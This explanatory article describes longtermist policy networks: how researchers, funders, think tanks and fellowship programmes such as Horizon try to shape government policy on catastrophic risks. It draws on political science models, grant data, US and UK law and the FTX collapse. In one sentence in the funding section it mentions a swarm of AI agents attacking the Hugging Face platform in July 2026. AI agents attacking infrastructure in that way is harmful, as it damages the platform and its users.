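# Longtermist policy networks and the reduction of global catastrophic risk

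## What a longtermist policy network is

A longtermist policy network is a loose group of researchers, funders, advocates and officials who try to get governments to reduce the risk of very large catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and loss of control over artificial intelligence. The best-known one grew out of research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and now does much of its work in Washington, London and the San Francisco Bay Area. It has no head office or membership list, and some of the people who do its work would not call themselves longtermists.

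Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word around 2017. The argument is that people who will live later matter as much as people alive today, that there may be far more of them than have lived so far, and that present actions can change how their lives go, or whether they live at all. MacAskill distinguishes this from strong longtermism, the view that the long-term future is *the* key priority rather than one of several. An official who holds the weaker view could still spend most of her time on other priorities, such as flood defences.

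Critics usually object to the last step, because nobody can predict the effects of a policy over a thousand years. Longtermists reply that a few events would have lasting effects that are easy to foresee, and that extinction is the clearest example. This is why a theory about the far future leads to so much work on pandemics and weapons.

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously damages human well-being on a global scale. Existential risk is a narrower term for the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed one person in ten and left societies able to recover would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown would count as existential even if nobody died. Some scholars prefer the broader term because defining "potential" requires a contested view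 of what humanity ought to become. The distinction often matters less in policy work, because the same laboratory rule or early-warning system can help against both kinds of risk.

Longtermist policy networks focus on governments because states own the nuclear weapons, license laboratories, run disease surveillance and sign treaties. States can also bind every company to a rule at once, which matters when a firm that pays for extra safety on its own loses ground to a rival that does not. Few others would pay to prevent a global catastrophe, since most of the benefit goes to foreigners and to people not yet born, who can neither vote for the measure nor buy it. Private effort is small by comparison, and proponents have put worldwide spending on explicitly longtermist work below 0.001% of gross world product. None of this strictly requires longtermism, and some people argue that concern for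 the living is enough to justify the same policies.

### Networks and ties

A policy network is a set of people and organisations, inside and outside government, who repeatedly exchange money, staff, information or support over a policy question. A tie is a link between two of them, such as a grant, a former job, a joint paper or a regular phone call.

A network therefore differs from an organisation, which has a boundary and someone who can give orders. A foundation can reject a think tank's application, but it cannot instruct a Senate aide. A network also differs from a social movement, which recruits people to a cause. Effective altruism, from which many of these networks' members and funders came, is a movement whose adherents use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of them give to malaria charities and have no involvement in policy.

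Critics often compare longtermist networks to lobbies, which is a closer comparison. A lobby presses officials on behalf of a client or membership whose interest is already settled. Some people in a longtermist network do this, but the network also includes researchers who are still debating what to ask for and some of the officials being lobbied.

### When outsiders influence policy

Political scientists have three models for groups like this, which differ in their explanations of what holds the group together and when governments listen to it.

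In *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Sharing all four distinguishes these communities from other groups. Interest groups and social movements share values but lack a common causal theory, while professions have a common theory but no joint purpose. Economists as a whole are therefore a profession, but Keynesians, or the followers of one school of development economics, might form an epistemic community.

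On this model, experts gain influence when officials are uncertain. An official who does not understand a problem cannot tell where her interest lies or which allies to look for. She usually doesn't notice this while she is following routine, but a crisis can disrupt that routine. She then turns to people who can explain what caused the trouble, how it connects with other problems, and what each response would probably do. The experts gain power partly by ruling options out. If some of them later take posts in ministries, their influence can outlast the crisis. Experts may also disrupt the routine themselves, with a finding that reaches the news.

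Haas's contributors disagreed about what leaders do at that point. Some, drawing on organisation theory, expected leaders to defer to whoever offers credible technical advice, while others expected them to take only advice that serves their existing goals. Haas thought both were possible, and added that experts whom politicians consult for political cover sometimes end up directing the policy.

Nuclear arms control fits the concept of an epistemic community very well. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credited an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the shared international understanding behind arms control. Much of biosecurity fits too, since the people who advise on dangerous pathogens have recognised training and a common body of knowledge. AI fits less well, because eminent computer scientists disagree flatly about whether loss of control is a serious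 danger. Haas noted that when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, politics tends to settle the matter more than technical merit does.

Haas held that members of an epistemic community, unlike those of an interest group, would withdraw from the debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs. This test seems hard to apply to longtermists. Human extinction can't be tested by experiment, and estimates of its probability rely heavily on expert judgement, so an anomaly that refutes their beliefs may never appear. Outsiders might therefore go decades without being able to tell a sincere expert from a stubborn advocate.

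The model's author also reported limits to it. One study in the 1992 collection, on the economists who planned the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, found that expert agreement carried over into policy only in areas away from the main political fights. Later work has explored those limits only partly. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) found that most of it was limited to groups of scientists and to single cases, although Haas had said plainly that members need not be scientists.

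Opponents are central to the advocacy coalition framework but marginal in Haas's account. Paul Sabatier and Christopher Weible restated the framework in *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007). They start from the policy subsystem, meaning everyone who regularly tries to influence policy on one subject in one territory, such as water policy in California. People in a subsystem who share core policy beliefs and coordinate to more than a trivial degree form an advocacy coalition. A coalition can include legislators, agency staff, researchers and judges, and a subsystem generally has two to five coalitions. Coordination may be strong, with members carrying out a common plan, or weak, with members watching what their allies do and acting to complement it.

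The framework sorts beliefs into three layers, and the layers turn out to be useful here:

- Deep core beliefs are general values that people mostly acquire in childhood and hardly ever give up. "Future people count as much as present ones" belongs here, though many longtermists came to it as adults.
- Policy core beliefs apply to a whole subsystem. An example would be that governments, and not companies alone, should decide whether a very capable AI model is safe to release.
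- Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the size of model at which a reporting duty begins.

A coalition forms around the middle layer. Two people can work together for years on pandemic policy while disagreeing about how much people in the year 3000 matter morally. Coalition members can even disagree about what causes the problem. Weible and Sabatier found that commercial and recreational fishers in California joined forces against marine reserves despite disagreeing about what was wrong with the fishery. This caused a split within the coalition but did not break it up. People who fear that criminals will misuse AI and people who fear that AI will escape human control are in a similar position when both want testing before release.

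The framework mainly predicts that argument by itself achieves little. People filter out unwelcome evidence and see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are, which the framework's literature calls the devil shift. Learning may change secondary beliefs, but it can take ten years or more. Major change comes through a negotiated agreement between coalitions or after a shock, such as an election, a recession or a disaster. Somebody has to exploit the shock, with money, information, public support, activists, capable leaders or, best of all, allies in posts with legal authority. Sabatier and Weible count placing allies in such posts among a coalition's major strategies.

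The advocacy coalition framework describes the fight over AI legislation much better than Haas does, because there the network faces organised opponents with theories of their own. I would rely on the framework's vocabulary more readily than on its predictions. Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, judged it largely descriptive, with hypotheses that are mostly rather trivial and have little empirical confirmation. Its adherents have kept revising it, and Jenkins-Smith and Weible, in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, gave an updated account more than thirty years after its conception. One revision concerns why coalition members coordinate. Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, in *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (2025), started from over 700 articles and analysed 45 documents in depth. Their review puts trust and access to resources beside matching beliefs, which the early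 literature treated as the main driver.

In *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment*, Hugh Heclo (1978) used the term "issue network" for a loose group of people in Washington who share knowledge of a policy problem but need not agree on the answer. He was arguing against the older idea of the "iron triangle", a closed arrangement between a congressional committee, an agency and an interest group. Members of an issue network come and go constantly, nobody is in charge, and material gain often matters less to them than intellectual or emotional commitment. People join by reading, watching, talking and continuing to try to act on the problem. The experts who count are those who know the debate in detail, whether or not they have formal training.

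On Heclo's account, outsiders can gain influence without a shock, whenever government takes on something complicated and needs people who understand it. Presidents end up choosing appointees from among them. But policies are hard to finish this way, and Heclo's example is President Carter's energy plan. Experts close to the conservation networks drafted it and largely bypassed the economists, which forced late amendments. Tax reformers, nuclear specialists and civil rights groups then joined in, and no one could form a coalition from all these knowledgeable people.

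AI policy as a whole looks much like this. The field is young, many of its specialists taught themselves, and they move between companies, think tanks and government every few years. This loose field contains tighter groups, some of which match Sabatier's coalitions and a few of which match Haas's communities. It is therefore usually wrong to say that "the network" supports a particular bill, because the support comes from a coalition within it.

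### The kinds of member

| Kind | Example | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research institute | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Studies how catastrophes could happen and what would make them less likely |
| Policy think tank | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, London | Turns research into proposals that a ministry can use |
| Advocacy group | Future of Life Institute, United States | Campaigns in public, as with its 2023 open letter for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
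| Fellowship programme | Horizon Institute for Public Service, Washington | Selects and trains people for limited periods of work in government offices and think tanks |
| Funder | Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 | Makes grants to many of the other members |
| Sympathetic official | Jason Matheny, at the White House in 2021–22 | Raises catastrophic risks where officials take decisions |
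| Company employee | Holden Karnofsky, at the AI developer Anthropic | Works on a developer's own safety commitments |

Think tanks mostly follow an insider strategy, working directly with officials and legislators. Advocacy groups lean towards an outsider strategy, using public campaigns to put pressure on the same people. People move between these types of organization, and their careers create many of the ties in the network. Matheny published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, later ran a research agency for the US intelligence services, and founded a think tank at Georgetown University before he joined the White House. Karnofsky helped to found Open Philanthropy.

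### From two institutes to a network

- 2002: The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the essay that gave existential risk its standard definition.
- 2005: Oxford opened the Future of Humanity Institute, with Bostrom as director.
- 2012: Cambridge followed with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.
- 2014: A group of academics and technologists founded the Future of Life Institute, which took the subject to a wider public.
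- 2017: The word "longtermism" came into use, and Open Philanthropy became independent of the charity evaluator GiveWell.
- 2019: Matheny's think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, opened in Washington.
- 2020: Ord's book *The Precipice* appeared in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.
- 2022: MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*; in November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a major source of money went with it.
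- 2023: The British government held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.
- 2024: Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute.
- 2025: Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving.

By 2026, the network had outlived the institute where it started. Unlike most organisations, a network can survive the loss of its founding office if its people stay connected.

### Who counts as a member

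An official might spend a year on a placement fellowship, stay on in government and think longtermism is bad ethics. Haas's definition would probably exclude her, since she lacks the shared values. Sabatier's would include her if she holds the same core policy beliefs and coordinates with the others. What she does now seems the better guide to whether she belongs. She is part of the network if she still swaps drafts with the think tank that hosted her and works with it on a pandemic bill, but not if the contact ended with the fellowship.

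The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security opened in 1998 as a centre for civilian biodefence, before effective altruism had a name. Open Philanthropy later became one of its large funders. The grants and the shared work on pandemics make the centre a member of the network, but its earlier achievements should not be credited to the network. Estimates of the network's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, can easily be too high if they include work that older institutions were doing anyway.

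Some groups share a funder with the network but little else. Open Philanthropy also gave money to California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing. California YIMBY is not a member, because the grant concerns another policy question and the group does no joint work with the network on catastrophes. Anyone who maps the network from a list of grants alone will include it by mistake, along with many animal welfare groups.

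A person or organisation is a member of the network if it has repeated ties to other members and works with them on reducing global catastrophic risk. Professed belief in longtermism is neither necessary nor sufficient. To avoid defining members only by reference to each other, one starts from a few undisputed members, such as the Cambridge centre and Coefficient Giving, and follows their ties outwards. Weible used a similar method in California. He asked organisations whom they sought to coordinate with, then checked whether the resulting clusters matched their beliefs. They largely did, which he could test only because he had not defined the clusters by belief.

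Ties also leave records in grant databases, CVs and lists of co-authors, whereas beliefs about the far future mostly do not. The rule still leaves some cases unclear, because ties weaken gradually and joint work ends. It also excludes some people who might seem to belong. For example, a legislator who reads *The Precipice* and writes a pandemic clause into a bill without talking to anyone has acted on longtermist grounds but is not a member.

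## How funding holds the network together

Grants are the easiest of the network's ties to trace, and many members would not exist without them. A think tank can survive losing a friendly official, but it can't operate for long without money for salaries. Grants also connect people who would otherwise have little reason to meet, since the same few funders read their proposals, introduce them to one another and sometimes hire them.

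### From gap to grant

Either the funder or the recipient can start a grant. Founders Pledge, which advises company founders on their giving, started one after talking to current and former policymakers about "track 2" dialogues. In these, retired officials and academics from rival powers discuss security unofficially. The policymakers complained that nobody could see the whole field, so some dialogues duplicated each other while other topics had none. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, its staff then worked with the US National Academy of Sciences to design a twice-yearly coordinating forum, which led to a $429,000 grant.

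More often the applicant makes the first move. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance set out the steps:

1. The applicant spends about an hour on a short expression of interest. Staff look mainly at the applicant's track record, judgement and theory of change, meaning the account of how the project would make a catastrophe less likely. Most applicants hear back within a week, usually without feedback.
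2. Those who pass write a full proposal, which takes two to six hours.
3. If the proposal looks promising, one member of staff investigates it. The investigator and the applicant revise the plan together and settle a budget, and the investigator also considers what could go wrong and whether the cost is reasonable.
4. A first grant is typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.
5. A grantee that wants more money goes back to its investigator. Coefficient may renew the grant, perhaps at a larger size, or let it end.

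A funder can withdraw by not renewing a grant. A group on a one-year grant has to start asking for the next one within months of receiving the first, often before it has produced much.

Coefficient closed this call in January 2026 and had its staff spend more time finding gaps themselves. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that some of its best grants had no applicant until staff recruited a founder. But he warns that a funder that thinks it has all the answers starts to treat grantees almost as subcontractors, and loses the benefit of what they know about their own field.

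The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a very different method. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good each further dollar would do. Tallinn draws similar curves for how much he wants to defer to each evaluator. Software then simulates how the evaluators would divide the money, and Tallinn can adjust the result. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the outcome for twelve evaluators in three panels, a main one and two smaller ones, one concerned with fairness and one with freedom. Applicants do not need majority support. The Future Society, a policy non-profit, got $336,000 entirely on the freedom panel's recommendation, and the Centre for the Governance of AI got $756,000 although the main panel gave it nothing.

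Grantees meet one another through this work. Two of the 2025 evaluators, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which applied for funding and received $1.6 million, nearly all of it from a panel on which neither man sat. People also move between grantees and funders. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Coefficient had funded early on, would run Coefficient's US AI policy grants. He knows the field far better than an outsider would, but he will also judge proposals from former colleagues and competitors.

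### Who gives how much

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, gives the broadest comparison of AI safety funders, though many of its figures are best guesses from public information. The table combines its figures with the funders' own.

| Funder | Latest figure | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | About $400 million in 2025 | AI safety of every kind, from public grants only |
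| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025 | AI safety of every kind, mostly other donors' money that it advises on |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.33 million in 2025 | Recommended grants, mostly on AI, including some that depend on matching gifts |
| Founders Pledge | $2.1 million in its 2024 report | Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which had taken in $5.1 million |
| Future of Life Institute | About $665 million in 2021 | One gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, which pays for its own campaigns as well as grants |

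None of these figures separates out policy spending. Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025. Subtracting that from $400 million leaves about $240 million for everything else, including governance, training and field-building, which gives a rough ceiling on its policy spending. The two numbers come from different counts, so the true ceiling could be much higher or lower.

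The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants allows a closer estimate. Fifteen recipients work mainly on AI policy, and together they account for about $9.4 million, a little over a quarter of the round. The largest of these grants was $1.6 million to the AI Policy Institute, known for its opinion polls. Outside AI, the fund recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $30,000 for a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster. For 2026, the fund budgeted $10–20 million for its main panel.

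Founders Pledge is small compared with these funders, but it supports areas where the larger AI funders give less. Its grants have supported talks between the US and China on nuclear weapons, and advocacy for protective equipment in national stockpiles. Its fund and six of its members also gave $550,000 during a funding gap to Global Shield, an advocacy group that addresses all global catastrophes together.

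### What the law lets each member do

Legal form determines whether a group may lobby, whether it may take sides in elections, and which donors it can attract.

| Form | Lobbying | Elections | Donors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US 501(c)(3) charity | Allowed within limits | May not support or oppose candidates | Can deduct gifts from taxable income |
| US 501(c)(4) group | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, if it is not the main activity | Cannot deduct gifts, and can usually stay anonymous |
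| US super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited spending for or against candidates, without giving to them or coordinating with them | Can give any amount, but the PAC must disclose their names |
| UK charity | Allowed in support of its charitable purpose | May not support a party or candidate | Can usually claim tax relief |

A 501(c)(3) charity may lobby within limits. Under an optional formula, a think tank that spends $2 million a year may use up to $250,000 of it for lobbying, with at most a quarter of that going to appeals for the public to contact legislators. Balanced research on a bill generally doesn't count as lobbying, even if it reaches a firm conclusion, as long as it doesn't call on readers to act. A private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying, but it can give general support to a charity that lobbies within its own limits. Unrestricted grants are therefore especially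 valuable to policy groups, but Coefficient Giving applied a higher standard to them than to grants for specific projects.

Groups that want both tax-deductible donations and freedom to lobby often set up a pair of organisations. Bridgespan's *Using All the Tools in the Toolkit* describes how one pair in New Mexico, OLÉ and the OLÉ Education Fund, worked for twelve years to get a constitutional amendment on early education before the voters. The charity could organise and educate, but the amendment needed a majority of legislators, and a change in who held those seats made that majority possible. In AI, the Center for AI Safety has a separate 501(c)(4) action fund. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $772,000 for the action fund and $289,000 for the charity.

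Super PACs can help elect a friendly legislator but can't help draft a bill. AI investors have also used them, with much larger sums than safety groups usually have.

A UK charity may campaign to change the law, but it can't exist for that purpose alone. Its trustees must show that the campaign serves a charitable aim, such as education or saving lives. A charity that spends more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning before a general election must also register with the Electoral Commission. London think tanks can easily brief ministers of either main party under these rules, but no UK legal form is directly equivalent to the American 501(c)(4) and also keeps the tax advantages of a charity.

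Legal requirements also create ties between members. A new group without charitable status, or a foreign group with American donors, needs an established charity to receive donations on its behalf. In 2025 Tallinn gave a grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London through Founders Pledge, and one to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy through Rethink Priorities, a research organisation.

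### Why funders have preferred research

The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress from 2023 until 2025, when it ran out of money. It wanted the government to license the most capable AI systems, with independent audits and emergency powers, which was much more than most of its peers asked for. By its own count it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills.

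The centre's former staff accept part of the blame. It hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and two of the founding team left early amid disagreements about direction. But the former staff think funders set an unreasonably high bar for advocacy. They estimate that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and that direct advocacy gets around 2.5% of AI safety money, or $20 million out of $800 million a year. The 2.5% figure is an interested party's guess, with a range of 1 to 15%, and private political grants could change it a lot.

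The centre's director also complained that no funder ever told him how many meetings or amendments $2 million ought to buy, so he couldn't plan for renewal. He had previously run public grants for homelessness services, where applicants earned points for things like getting clients insured, and he wanted AI funders to use a similar system. Coefficient published criteria for its AI governance call but didn't say how much each one counted. It invited proposals for research, training, general support and "other" projects, so a lobbying campaign had no obvious category.

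A points system would have made decisions easier to predict and to challenge. It would probably not have made them much more accurate, because nobody knows how many congressional meetings lower the risk of a catastrophe, and groups would hold more meetings if they were paid for each one. Funders of research have the same difficulty, because they can learn little from citations about whether a paper made anyone safer.

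Funders mainly fear that advocacy can do harm. A bad research paper usually does little harm beyond wasting its budget. A clumsy campaign can make an issue partisan or help pass a poor law, and Congress rarely repeals a law outright. It may also use up the few minutes that a congressional aide has for the subject, so that a better group can't get a meeting. The centre's former staff reply that contact creates interest, and they point to Representative Bill Foster, who came to their demonstration of AI risks and has since attended other events. Foster is a physicist who already followed the subject, so his case is weak evidence for their claim.

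Funded research also contributed to a famous success, the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites the Act as an inspiration. Foundations had funded research behind it, but Senators Nunn and Lugar had to get the idea through Congress, so the example supports paying for research when somebody is ready to act on it. The centre and its funders disagreed about whether AI policy had enough such people in 2025.

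The Center for AI Policy's closure is weak evidence that funders reject advocacy as such. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed the center, and Open Philanthropy had backed Americans for Responsible Innovation, a larger Washington advocacy group. The ratio of researchers to advocates is better evidence that funders prefer research, though tax law partly explains that ratio, since many foundations and donor funds cannot easily give to a 501(c)(4).

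### Measuring dependence

Suppose that a think tank gets 60% of its budget from one funder, 20% from a second, and 10% each from two more. One common measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares:

0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42

A group with a single funder scores 1, and a group with four equal funders scores 0.25. Because the shares are squared, larger ones count for more, and the largest funder accounts for 0.36 of the 0.42.

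If the largest funder leaves, a group with a budget of $1 million has $400,000 left. If salaries make up most of its costs, it can keep about four of ten staff. The other three funders would have to give two and a half times as much to restore the budget. Their shares are now 50, 25 and 25%, which gives an index of 0.375, so the group looks less dependent after losing more than half its income. The index is useful for warning of this risk before a funder leaves, but it doesn't measure financial health, so anyone using it should also look at the budget.

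It also assumes that funders decide independently, which they often don't. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges, partly to encourage grantees to find other donors. The Centre for the Governance of AI got $696,000 of its $756,000 as matching pledges. A group that relied on its main funder for the money to be matched could lose the match too if that funder withdrew. In the example above, losing the funder that provides 60% of the group's budget might then cost it 70%.

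According to the bulletin's 2025 figures, Coefficient provided nearly three-quarters of all AI safety funding, and the concentration index was about 0.55. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 would lower the index to just under 0.4, because they include $350 million moved by Longview and $250 million from a new funder, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in the AI developer OpenAI. These forecasts should be treated with caution. The bulletin forecasts that Coefficient's AI giving will rise to $1 billion in 2026, but in March Coefficient's chief executive thought it might not increase dramatically. If he is right, the index would fall further, but total funding would also be lower than forecast.

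Coefficient has been trying to reduce its dependence on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Other donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, but roughly four-fifths still came from the couple. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's philanthropy centre, that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", the pace at which a fortune eventually runs out. The network's largest source of money is therefore not meant to last for ever, though grantees may well have decades to prepare.

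Some grantees have also found funders outside effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants totalling $1,167,513 to an organisation that runs dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. The Packard Foundation, which has no roots in effective altruism, lists another $450,000 for the same dialogues in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. International diplomacy appeals to older foundations, and a group whose case rests entirely on the risk of human extinction would probably find it harder to attract them.

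Small funders can close too. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, having made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million since 2017. Its successor began with about $1 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The old fund's average grant was only about $42,000, so few established think tanks will feel the loss, but newcomers may, because it often gave people their first grant.

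### What the collapse of FTX did

The Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments, and it seemed likely to become a second large funder alongside Open Philanthropy. Its staff resigned together on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

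Some grantees had made plans around money they had been promised but had not yet received, and now had to find another funder or drop the work. Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group run by Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel, lost its main backer and its director within weeks. It had been pressing Congress for tens of billions of dollars for pandemic prevention, and few other groups were lobbying full-time for that. Biosecurity therefore lost some of its political capacity for reasons unrelated to the field.

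Grantees that already had the money also risked having to return it. American bankruptcy law lets creditors' representatives recover some gifts that a company made in the two years before it failed, if it was insolvent or meant to defraud. A recipient can defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith and gave something of value in return. A charity has usually given nothing in return, so good faith may not be enough. The sensible course was to stop spending the grant and call a lawyer.

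Effective Ventures, the charity group that then housed the Centre for the Governance of AI, agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, equal to what it had received in 2022. The UK Charity Commission also opened an inquiry into the group's British arm. In 2023 the estate sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million in payments. Having to return past grants can make losing a funder much worse than in the earlier calculation. If the think tank in the example had already spent its $600,000 and the estate demanded it back, the remaining $400,000 of income would not cover the debt.

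Open Philanthropy, the remaining large funder, could not simply replace the lost money. It invited applications from groups that had lost Future Fund money, but it also paused most of its new longtermist commitments for about two months while it worked out how high its standards now had to be. It had more applicants for each dollar, and a bad year for technology shares had already shrunk the fortune that funded it. The collapse of FTX could therefore delay grants even to groups that had no connection to it.

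Having two large funders protected the network less than it seemed to, because both fortunes came from technology and fell in 2022. The same weakness could return, since much of the new money AI safety groups expect would come from people who own shares in AI companies, and a crash in those shares would shrink several funders' fortunes at once.

### One large funder or many

A dominant funder can see most of the field, so it can notice when five groups are writing the same report, and can fund a research institute, a think tank and the training of congressional fellows as parts of one plan. It can also wait years for a grant to produce results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became a training programme for AI safety researchers. The programme's first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 at a time. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s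 CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, gives a more recent example. After a swarm of AI agents attacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI turned to Redwood Research, a group that Coefficient had helped to start and still finances.

The drawback is that one funder's judgements shape the field. A group that Coefficient rejects may have no other source for a large grant, and a line of work that Coefficient's staff underrate may never be properly tested. Applicants learn what the funder likes and tailor their proposals to it. Some critics also suspect that grantees keep quiet about their funder's mistakes. New donors who follow Coefficient's recommendations help less with these problems than the size of their donations suggests, because they add money without adding independent judgement.

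Having more funders makes it easier for both good and harmful projects to get money. Suppose that each funder wrongly rejects 30% of good projects and wrongly accepts 10% of harmful ones, and that a project needs only one funder's approval. Going from one funder to four that decide independently would cut the share of good projects that fail to get money from 30% to less than 1%, but would raise the share of harmful projects that go ahead from 10% to 34%. Real funders talk to one another and share assumptions, so both effects will be weaker in practice.

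The case for many independent funders is strong in research, where a bad grant mostly wastes money. It is more mixed in lobbying, because one reckless campaign can harm everyone else's efforts. Funders could still keep separate budgets and consult each other about campaigns that might do damage. A single dominant funder makes coordination easy, but every grantee then depends on that funder's fortune and its staff's judgment.

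Grantees can partly protect themselves against losing their main funder by holding a year's reserves, which would give them time to look for another. Longer grants with a notice period would do much the same. Both leave less money for new projects, so a funder that judges each grant by what it achieves this year will tend to provide too little of either.

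## How fellowships place people in government

Some of the network's grants pay the salaries of placement fellows, who work for a limited time in a government office or think tank. Fellows bring knowledge that the office lacks. Many stay in policy afterwards, so paying one year's salary can create a tie that lasts much longer.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, in Washington, runs the network's best-known government fellowship, which is for specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Its first two cohorts had 15 and 20 fellows, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. By July 2026 Horizon counted more than 100 fellows and alumni.

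### From application to first day

Horizon's application process for its 2027 cohort takes most of a year. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and most fellows will start work the following summer, according to the call reprinted in full in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

Applicants need to know a technology well, but they don't need a particular degree or any policy experience. Past fellows include engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors. Horizon advertises to people well outside effective altruism through university careers pages, such as those at Binghamton and Rutgers. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and do a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November.

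From January to March, the new fellows train part-time and online, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of technology specialists from across the policy world and can make useful contacts before they have an office.

Matching takes place in April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews, but each office makes its own choice. Horizon reports that nearly all fellows find a place and that most have several offers. This is partly because the fellows are good, but also because an office has little reason to refuse a trained specialist who costs it nothing.

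Horizon pays the salary, which depends on experience:

| Level | Typical experience | Base salary | First term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, including leadership | $190,000 or more | 12 months |

Fellows also receive $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. A mid-level fellow can therefore cost $153,000 a year, not counting Horizon's spending on selection and training. A $1 million grant would pay for about six fellows.

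The host organisation directs and supervises a fellow's work. Past hosts include the Departments of Commerce and State, the military research agency DARPA, and the Senate Commerce Committee. A fellow in Congress typically does what other policy aides do, such as briefing the member, meeting lobbyists, preparing questions for a hearing and commenting on draft bills. A fellow at an agency might spend months on a single rule.

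In the 2027 round, junior fellows can go only to think tanks, but some earlier fellows went to work in Congress very young. Charlie Mlcek, who graduated in 2025, joined the House Energy and Commerce Committee as an AI policy fellow. In Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*, he says he was the first person to receive Horizon's congressional fellowship straight out of college.

Horizon also runs a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, to get people who already have policy experience into executive branch offices as soon as possible.

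### What fellows do next

Fellows may be able to renew for a second term, and some hosts offer them permanent jobs. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government roles, including posts at the State Department and the Department of War. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gave an earlier figure of 100%, based on far fewer people.

These figures are weak evidence of the fellowship's counterfactual effect. Someone who spends months applying for a policy job in Washington probably wants a policy career already. If, for example, 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed selection found policy jobs anyway, the fellowship would have added about 30 people to the field for every 100 fellows, rather than 90. Horizon could estimate the effect by following up its rejected finalists. It would also need to check whether its fellows got more senior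 jobs, or got them sooner, since a fellowship can speed up a career that would have happened without it.

### Other ways to get expertise into government

TechCongress is older than Horizon and uses much the same model, but it doesn't have the same roots in effective altruism. Travis Moore founded it after six years as an aide to a Democratic member of the House, where he often couldn't find anyone to explain a technical issue. He copied a programme that brings health professionals to Congress for a year. According to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists the 15 people in its sixteenth cohort, whose subjects range from AI to energy policy.

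Moore says that two-thirds of TechCongress graduates move into public service or non-profit organisations. Horizon's figure is higher, at 90%, but it includes any full-time policy role, and TechCongress recruits many people from technology companies who may always have planned to return.

The other programmes differ mainly in whether they place new people or teach people who already have posts.

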